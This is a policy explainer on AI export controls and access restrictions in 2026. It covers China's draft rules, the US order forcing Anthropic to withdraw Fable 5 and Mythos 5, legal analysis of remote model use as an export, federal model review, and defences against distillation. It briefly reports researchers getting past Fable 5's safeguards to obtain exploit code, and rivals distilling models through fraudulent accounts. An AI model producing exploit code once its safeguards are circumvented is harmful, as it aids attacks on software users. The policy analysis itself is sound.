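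Rong reaches the same conclusion about Qwen3.8-Max, an open model from Alibaba with 2.4 trillion parameters, and about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is below the size limit but ranks in the global top ten. But the exclusion does not apply to ERNIE 5.0, a model from the search company Baidu with more than two trillion parameters, because Baidu has not published its weights. These are Rong's own readings, as the ministries have not named any models.

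The exclusion probably does not cover all of a developer's technology. Published weights let anyone run K3, but they do not reveal all the data and methods that Moonshot used to train it. If the unpublished data and methods count as restricted technology, Moonshot would still need permission to sell them to a foreign company.

The two designs differ most over weights that a developer is about to publish. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an American company could have published the weights of a model of any size without a licence, even though it would have needed one to send the same weights privately to a customer in India. BIS was in effect relying on companies' commercial interest in keeping their best models closed.

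Under China's draft, developers must apply for a licence to openly release a new model if it is restricted, but officials promise to grant the licence automatically, with almost no delay before export. For now this is a small burden on developers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as an attempt to limit transfers of strategically important tools, but Chinese companies have won many foreign users by giving models away, and the ministries say they want to encourage open source.

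Automatic licensing would nevertheless give Beijing advance notice of each major release and a procedure for stopping one, neither of which the American design gave Washington. If officials later decided a model was too valuable or too dangerous to publish, they could start examining applications without changing any of the technical tests. The United States loosened its control on the H200 in the same way.

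China's system may turn out to differ less from the American tiers than the draft suggests. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the two, saying that China regulates the act of exporting instead of sorting countries into camps, and the tests do apply to every destination. But the commerce ministry promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and officials can consider the buyer's country when deciding on ordinary licences.

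### Using a model without receiving it

The Chinese ministry's explanation separates the ways a foreign customer can use a model by whether restricted technology leaves China. The control covers installing a restricted model on servers abroad, but not access through an API, an app, a website or online software. If the Chinese company installs the model on its own cloud abroad, it can get an automatic licence, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* explains. If it gives the model to a foreign bank to run on the bank's machines, it should expect a full review.

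The ministry exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own phone or computer, even though these give foreign users the weights. Officials presumably accept this because a model small enough for a phone is much weaker than the one it came from. The ministry has not said how small a lightweight version must be.

| What the developer does | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | China's draft |
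|---|---|---|
| Leaves existing open weights online | No licence | No licence |
| Publishes the weights of a new frontier model | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Sends closed frontier weights to a foreign customer | Licence, except for companies in allied countries | Licence |
| Offers the model through an API | No licence for the weights | No licence for a restricted model |

The last entry needs a qualification because the ministry's assurance about APIs covers models on the restricted list and does not mention prohibited ones. A company that trained a model on core data therefore cannot be sure that it may offer foreigners even online access. For every other model, Chinese developers can keep selling online access abroad as long as the weights stay in China. The AI Diffusion Rule left American developers the same freedom. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic went further than either control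 because it restricted who could use the company's models at all.

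## Can a government bar foreigners from using a running AI model?

The US Commerce Department did this for 18 days in June 2026, and no court decided whether it had the power. Its order to Anthropic is the only US export control so far on the use of a model, rather than on its weights or the chips that train it.

### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for general use, and its filters blocked a wide range of cybersecurity requests, including many harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

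At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, the company now needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access to it, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so.

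In export law, "foreign person" covers companies incorporated abroad and, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed online.

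The shutdown cut off many users the government did not want to stop, including American companies and the British government's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list named more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

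Under the second letter, access depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. A French engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American power company but not at a company that wasn't on the list. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported way around its safeguards in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models, to warn officials quickly about serious misuse, and to set aside staff and computing power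 for joint research. The law firm Steptoe describes such promises as conditions of Fable's return.

### Two accounts of the cause

Neither side disputes that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified flaws in software and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

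The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the weakness was and how the company responded. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the administration's. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it refused. In his view, the weakness made a cyber weapon usable, and the export control was a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

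Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had presented their evidence only verbally. It described the flaws the model had found as minor and already known. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so recalling models over one narrow failure would stop every new release. Anthropic did not say whether it had received and refused a request to withdraw Fable 5, as Sacks claimed.

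Later tests support Anthropic's position on how serious the danger was. The company gave the same tasks to several weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Every model it tried could reproduce the code from the Amazon report. If that is right, the order kept almost nothing from a foreign hacker, who could have used a Chinese model. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but the government has published no competing tests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

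Officials may have had other motives. According to one report, they also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, treats the report cautiously because it had a single source. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

Others suspected a political grudge was behind the June order. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company was fighting the label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar capabilities. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, found the order "baffling" because the same government was making it easier to sell advanced chips to China.

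A security scare explains the timing of the order better than a grudge does. Commerce acted within days of the launch, after a warning from one of Anthropic's investors, and lifted the order once Anthropic had blocked the reported technique. But a security scare does not explain why Commerce barred foreigners everywhere from two models when other models could do the same work. It also does not explain why the order included Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and which had fewer safeguards by design.

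### The two provisions

An is-informed letter applies an existing legal power to a particular company, so Commerce had to name the power it was using. It had often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, including to Nvidia and AMD in 2022. The letters frequently come before public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was much broader than earlier ones because it applied to foreigners everywhere.

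Lutnick cited two provisions. One, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, or support their work.

Mayer Brown accepts that Commerce had some factual basis for seeing such a risk, given reports of the models' offensive capabilities. But the order relies on a regulation about the spies of a few named countries, which is an odd basis for barring a Canadian programmer or a Japanese bank. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the regulation this way.

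Commerce could reply that the regulation is meant to prevent diversion, and that a hostile agency can open an account through a front company in any country. BIS later used similar reasoning when it restricted chip exports to Malaysia and four other countries. The argument is weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees, because the company knew who they were.

The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Lutnick may have added it because it is not tied to a list of hostile countries. An advanced AI model is an emerging technology in the ordinary sense.

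It was less clear whether Commerce had followed the right procedure. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process they believed the same section required. They also asked what evidence Commerce had of a military-intelligence risk, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could be restored. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler maintained that Commerce's letter needed no interagency review.

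Commerce can use either provision only if the restricted activity is an export, a re-export or a transfer. Sending a copy of a model abroad clearly qualifies, but Anthropic's customers never received a copy.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce had two ways to call the use of Fable 5 an export. It could argue that the model was leaving the country, or that Anthropic was releasing it to a foreigner, which counts as a "deemed export" even inside the United States. Three cases show how differently these arguments work:

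- An Anthropic engineer in San Francisco, who is a British citizen without permanent residence, works directly with the weights.
- A student from Brazil uses Fable 5 in a Boston library.
- A programmer in Toronto uses it through an API.

Commerce has its strongest case for restricting a foreign engineer's access to the weights, because giving that access is probably a release of technology, as the Harvard Law Review accepts. Rozenshtein, a law professor, also thinks weights are the best fit for export control. But a control on weights alone would not have stopped any customer from using Fable 5. It would have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. Commerce exempted those employees in its second letter, and so gave up the part of the order with the strongest legal basis.

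BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that potential access alone is not a release either. The foreigner has to learn something about the technology itself. A Brazilian student who asks Fable 5 to summarise a novel sees only text on a screen and learns nothing about the model's weights or design.

Another problem for Commerce is that the deemed-export rule excludes object code. An American company can let a foreign employee in Boston run controlled software without a deemed-export licence, as long as it does not share the source code. Using a finished model seems closer to running a program than to reading its source code. The exclusion does not cover the programmer in Toronto, though, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export.

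The programmer in Toronto can rely on BIS's own advice instead. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency said that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown points out that companies had relied on these opinions for years and that the opinions were still on BIS's website when the letter arrived. The House of Representatives evidently read the law the same way when it passed the Remote Access Security Act.

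BIS can reinterpret its own regulations, and it was not thinking about software that can find security flaws by itself when it wrote the 2009 opinion. Someone who rented a computer in 2009 had to know what to do with it, whereas a Fable 5 customer can ask the model for expertise they lack. That is a good reason to reconsider the old advice. But Commerce sent one company a letter that assumed it had the authority to restrict access, without announcing a new interpretation or explaining why the old one no longer applied.

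The government had trouble even saying what kind of item a model is. Mayer Brown notes that the AI Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights, not models as such. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have been written with systems like Fable 5 in mind.

Anthropic might also have relied on the exception for published software, a defence the Harvard Law Review calls plausible because so many people could use Fable 5. The defence looks weak, because Anthropic's customers could obtain only answers, not software that they could pass on. If public use were enough to make software "published", a company could escape export controls on almost any program by offering it online. Mythos 5 would not have qualified on any reading, because it was available only to selected partners.

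### Answers and copies

The government has a better argument based on what the model produces. The EAR treats information as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and the regulations cover some equipment and software for attacking computer systems. If an American engineer emailed a foreign client the knowledge needed to build such a tool, the email could be an export. Rozenshtein suggests the same might be true when a foreign user gets that knowledge from a model. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user plainly receives the text.

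Treating a model's answers as exports fits the danger that officials described, but not the order they wrote. Their letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Most answers would not help build any such item. Fable 5 was helping lawyers draft documents and programmers fix websites, and that help is not a weapons export just because another user might ask for something dangerous.

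To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so the legal case depends on disputed facts about the safeguards. Anthropic's tests would also matter, because the regulations require that the information be necessary for the controlled purpose, and it is hard to call an answer from Fable 5 necessary when half a dozen other models can give it.

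The government's other argument concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this. If export controls are meant to keep a capability from a rival, it seems arbitrary to forbid sending the rival the model file but allow it to rebuild much of that capability through the API.

The Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. A skilled programmer can recover something like the original source code this way, though the work is slow and difficult. The rule still does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, so the Review argues that the possibility of distillation should not make every chat with a model a release.

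That comparison works well for ordinary users but less well for a company that distils a model. A programmer in Toronto who asks 50 questions a day transfers almost none of Fable 5's ability, while a developer that collects millions of answers for training may transfer a lot. A rule against bulk collection would be easier to defend than a rule against foreigners. It would need to cover accounts in American names, because a foreign developer can hire an American to ask the questions.

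| What the government controls | Whom this affects | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign employees who handle them; anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Little for closed weights; free speech if the developer wants to publish them |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who ask for dangerous information | Commerce must show which controlled item the answer helps to make or use |
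| Bulk collection of answers | Developers who train models on them | BIS has never treated this as a release |
| All use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS's own opinions suggest that ordinary remote use is not an export |

The administration could have looked for powers outside export control. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so American law can stop companies from serving customers abroad over the internet. Those sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency.

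But that act does not let the government restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The Harvard Law Review considers a 2019 emergency order on communications technology but finds it a poor fit because the order deals with threats from foreign products entering the United States.

### The customer who sued

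Anthropic chose to negotiate, so the first legal challenge came from one of its customers. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. The company described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026).

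Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to suspend it in the meantime. It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also claimed that the model and its answers were informational materials. That claim would have been hard to win, because the exemption for such materials is in IEEPA and Commerce had relied on a different law. The argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers was much stronger, because it raised the question of whether using a model is an export.

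The court never reached either argument because Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. Shutzer, a lawyer at Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That is somewhat overstated, because officials had a report from Amazon, though they had not shown it to the public or to the customers who lost access.

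A government can avoid a ruling this way again. An order that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a judge has heard full arguments, but it may still seriously damage a small company. The developer has the most at stake and the best evidence, but it needs the government's goodwill for its next release. HSF Kramer's lawyers conclude that cooperation may get companies better results than a lawsuit. That may be sensible for each company, but if they all cooperate, the courts will have few chances to clarify the law.

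### Are weights speech?

Developers can also challenge controls on models under the American constitution. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, judges accepted that source code could be protected speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can argue that they deserve the same protection, and that requiring a licence therefore restrains speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow.

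The comparison between source code and model weights is imperfect because a person can read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody learns much by reading a list of a trillion numbers produced during training. The government would argue that it was regulating what weights do when someone runs them. Developers would answer that researchers study, modify and build on weights, and that information can be worth sharing even if it is hard to read.

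In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) regards the question as unsettled but argues that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections, whether or not a court would require them. When courts allow the government to license speech at all, they generally expect clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. A system with those features would also help developers plan their releases.

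Commerce did not say publicly what level of capability its order to Anthropic treated as unacceptable, or what would persuade it to lift the restriction. Even when the department relaxed the order on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirements if circumstances changed.

The free-speech argument about weights would still have helped Anthropic little, because the company did not intend to publish them. Its customers, who wanted to ask questions and read the answers, might have claimed a right to receive information, but that separate argument depends on whether a court would treat a machine's answer as speech. The argument about weights matters much more for open-weight developers, since a licence requirement would stop them from publishing.

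### What the lifting left undecided

Commerce lifted the order without withdrawing its reasoning, and it never explained that reasoning in public. It is still unclear whether ordinary use of a model over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown describes two readings. On the narrow reading, Commerce wanted to keep foreigners from getting offensive cyber tools from two models and used whatever legal power was most readily available. On the broad reading, any American company that sells access to an AI model might need licences for its foreign customers, and perhaps for the foreign employees who maintain its systems.

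BIS's later conduct fits the narrow reading better. Its November 2026 rule on rented computing power controlled the chips instead of declaring remote access an export, and it put no new control on models. BIS would have had less need for this indirect method if it were confident that it could regulate every use of a model from abroad. But it did not renounce that power, and another letter would take effect as quickly as the one in June.

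It is also unclear how dangerous a model must be before a government can restrict it. Hoefer distinguishes two possible standards. Under the first, a government can restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something not already available elsewhere. Anthropic's defence assumed this standard, and on the company's evidence, Fable 5 could not have been restricted under it. Under the second, a government can restrict any model with a sensitive skill, which would cover nearly every advanced model.

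The looser test has serious arguments in its favor. A government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, and proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may come too late. Hoefer also thinks the looser test is easier to administer, because officials need to test only one model rather than compare it with every other model in the world. But if a similar model is already available from China, restricting the American one mostly hurts its users. Commerce could settle the matter by publishing technical criteria. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could do this through a temporary category on the control list, which it uses for items without a permanent entry yet.

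Barring only foreigners has become more practical. While the order was in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer, whose lawyers presume that it did so to comply. In June, the company had to either defy the government or cut off its American customers too. A developer that knows its users' nationalities could obey the next such order by cutting off only foreigners, and fewer Americans would then be angry enough to take its side.

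## How is access to AI models restricted without a licence rule?

Ten days before the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced AI models and disclaimed any licensing system. Since then, officials have influenced who gets a new model mainly through requests to its developer. Developers also refuse customers under their own policies, some of which are broader than any American export rule.

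### A review that developers may decline

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), dated 2 June, gave officials 60 days to produce a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together.

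Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the partners, though press reports often described them as a wait before public release. It also points out that the order sets no date by which anyone else gets the model. A developer and the government could in principle restrict it to the partners indefinitely. The order also contains no criteria for choosing partners.

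The order says its section on model review does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit applies only to the section itself, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, so the order did not stop Commerce from using export controls against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer could not rely on it to sue if officials kept a model for 45 days, and neither could a hospital that officials left off a partner list.

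A developer that declines the review faces no penalty under the order, but the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that it may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies a risk for the government, that major developers will stay out and leave gaps in its knowledge.

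### The GPT-5.6 preview

Officials had not finished the framework when OpenAI was ready to release its GPT-5.6 models in late June. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to release them first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The US government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

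OpenAI complied on 26 June by holding back all three versions, from Sol, the strongest, to Luna, a cheap and fast one. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI objected that this way of granting access kept good tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, and should not become the long-term default.

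About 20 organisations got the GPT-5.6 models at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On the same day, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again. So for a short time, Mythos 5, which was under a legal order, had more approved users than GPT-5.6, which its developer was holding back on request.

It is not clear who chose the 20 companies. Axios described them as government-approved, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. Nobody published the selection criteria, and companies that were left out could do little but wait 13 days, until OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July after more testing (Hogue-Spears, *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*).

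### The unpublished framework

Officials met the 1 August deadline for the framework but did not publish it. Most public information about it comes from people who heard about it at or after White House meetings with developers on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. The June order tied coverage to cyber skills alone, whereas "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, so officials may have widened the review since June.

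Officials from several agencies carry out the review. During the review, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) draws attention to the limit on employees. Developers use unreleased models in their own work, which many earlier proposals for governing AI overlooked.

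The framework excludes open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them after release. Administration officials told companies that they might extend it to open models later, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). A voluntary review could do little about Chinese open models. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Some American open-weight developers dislike the exemption because customers may prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

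There is a reasonable case for keeping the cyber benchmark secret. Nvidia repeatedly designed chips to stay just below published limits, and a developer that knew the benchmark could do the same with a model. But that doesn't justify hiding which officials make the decision, how long they have or how they pick trusted partners, since knowing these things wouldn't help anyone cheat on the test.

On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner reports that it was still secret in mid-October and asks whether it prevents developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models. Officials also told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause its public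 reports on models while they carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers how companies supervise themselves. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks.

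None of this determines who may use a model, but the accord could affect access indirectly, for instance if an auditor finds that a company's filters don't work and the board delays a launch. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for carrying it out, including the end of the month for hiring auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

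### Customers whom developers vet

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos before any official asked it to. In April 2026 the company announced that an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. It gave access only to about 50 organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

Anthropic then planned to add another 70 organisations, but the White House opposed this. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the existing users and the government. The second concern was unrelated to keeping the model from dangerous people. So even in the spring, Anthropic could not choose its customers entirely freely.

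OpenAI varies what its models will do depending on the customer. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks the identity of security professionals and then lets them make requests that the company's filters would otherwise block, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5-Cyber Amid Growing AI Cybersecurity Race*. The most permissive tier in spring 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for organisations that protect critical infrastructure or do other advanced security work. It was meant to be less likely to refuse requests than the ordinary GPT-5.5, but not much more skilled.

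Even these users could not get help with stealing passwords or deploying malware, and from 1 June individual members had to use a phishing-resistant login method, as Claw Times reported. OpenAI's approach is far more selective than the order to Anthropic, which cut off users regardless of what they used the model for. Ordinary customers can still use OpenAI's model, but it refuses some requests. The system depends on OpenAI's ability to recognise dangerous requests, and the company concedes that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate work because attack and defence can look alike at first.

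### Countries, owners and identity documents

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and China and Russia are not on them. No American export rule required the companies to exclude these countries from ordinary chatbot use. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries in July 2024, although Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, continued to serve eligible business customers in China.

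A Chinese company can get around a block on Chinese internet addresses by using a model from an office in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore barred companies from using its models, wherever they operate, if they are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it does not offer its services. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that some used foreign subsidiaries to get access to its models. An executive estimated the lost revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars.

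Anthropic's ban is broader than the subsidiaries rule that BIS issued less than four weeks later. It covers even a Chinese-owned furniture shop in Berlin with no link to the Entity List. The truce with China suspended the BIS rule but did not affect Anthropic's policy.

Identity checks make such bans harder to evade. Since 2025, OpenAI has required many API customers to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using its most advanced models. The ID must come from a supported country and can verify only one organisation every 90 days. The check identifies who opened an account, but not who is using it or who owns the company.

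A developer that checked nationality using only passports would exclude permanent US residents, whom export law treats like Americans. To apply the law correctly, it would also need to collect immigration records.

### Measures against distillation

Distillation is hard to prevent because the rival needs only ordinary answers in large numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 per account, about two weeks' use for a programmer who asks 50 questions a day. A limit on each account would miss much of this traffic unless it was low enough to annoy normal customers.

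Anthropic said it was looking for patterns across accounts, such as many users sending similar requests at the same time or paying in the same way. It also tightened checks on the types of account that distillers had used most, including those for students and start-ups, and shared what it found with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. In many products, OpenAI and Anthropic show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, because the full reasoning is especially useful for training a rival model. As a result, honest users see less of how the model reached an answer.

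These systems will make mistakes, because a university team that tests a model with a hundred thousand similar questions can look a lot like a distiller. Both companies let users appeal a suspension, but the company that imposed it also reviews the appeal, and it has good reason not to explain exactly which pattern it detected.

The government has played a smaller part so far. Senior officials complained more loudly about Chinese distillation in summer 2026, and Axios reported that Commerce had weighed using the Entity List in response to Chinese models. Listing a developer such as Moonshot would clearly restrict its purchases of chips and software. It might also stop the company from buying answers from AI models, but that depends on whether using a model over the internet is an export, which the June order left unsettled.

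### Compared with an export licence

| Arrangement | Who decides | Criteria | What a refused user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review of covered models | The head of the National Security Agency designates models; several agencies review them | Classified benchmark; unpublished framework | Nothing under the order |
| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI and White House officials | Never published | Wait for general release |
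| Vetted access to Mythos or cyber tools | The developer, sometimes under official pressure | Identity and defensive purpose | Ask the developer again |
| Country and ownership bans | The developer | Location; majority ownership | Very little |
| Suspension for distillation | The developer | Patterns of use, mostly secret | Appeal to the developer |
| Export licence | Commerce, with other departments | Published rules and review policies | The exporter can appeal within Commerce |

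Even the licence system offers less protection than the table suggests. The exporter applies for the licence, so a foreign customer usually depends on its supplier to argue the case. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary court review.

Informal restrictions take effect faster than licensing. OpenAI changed its launch plans within days, and a developer can close an account in seconds. Officials are supposed to decide a licence application or send it to the President within 90 days, although this period pauses when they ask for more information. But a licence can cover repeated shipments for years, while the federal review is repeated for each new covered model.

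Some informal arrangements are more precise than a licence, and others are less precise. OpenAI's cyber programme can give two employees of the same bank different access. The GPT-5.6 preview excluded nearly everyone, including Americans, from three models of very different strength. A licence falls somewhere in between, since officials can attach conditions on quantity, location and resale.

A licence is also easier to plan for. BIS keeps individual applications confidential, but exporters can read the rules and calculate whether a chip needs a licence. China also publishes its requirements for releasing AI services domestically. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. Hogue-Spears, who considers the system intrusive but predictable, reports that 346 services had registered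 by April 2025. The system also imposes political censorship that American companies would refuse, so it is a poor model in other respects.

These arrangements are not very durable. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI in January 2025, and a developer can change its terms at any time. Formal rules have not always lasted longer. BIS suspended its subsidiaries rule after six weeks. But an informal restriction can remain after the reasons for it are gone, because it has no comment period or expiry date to prompt a review.

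### Is it licensing in all but name?

Critics on both left and right think the Trump administration has created a licensing system in practice. From the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step amounts to licensing but the sequence does: the government sets a secret standard, helps choose the early users, and has shown that it can shut down a model it dislikes. The think tank quotes an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for GPT-5.6 the day before its general release. It also worries about favouritism, since officials could secretly make one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other.

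The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and added that the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The administration says developers remain free to release what they like. A White House official said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted". The order supports this reading because it sets no penalty and relies on no law that would let officials impose one. According to Axios' source, OpenAI was already working with the government on the release before Anthropic shut down its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation.

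Large developers may even want the system. Just Security argues that official approval gives them legitimacy and makes it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to ask for mandatory evaluations. Weeks later, OpenAI objected to how the government was controlling access to GPT-5.6, but a company can want compulsory tests without wanting officials to approve its customers.

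The critics describe what happened in June more accurately. A developer with a model as capable as Mythos knew that Commerce could send a letter on a Friday afternoon and that no court was likely to intervene before the damage was done. If David Sacks's account of the Fable 5 dispute is right, officials turned to compulsion as soon as asking failed. A request backed by that power is not voluntary in the everyday sense, even if the official never mentions the power.

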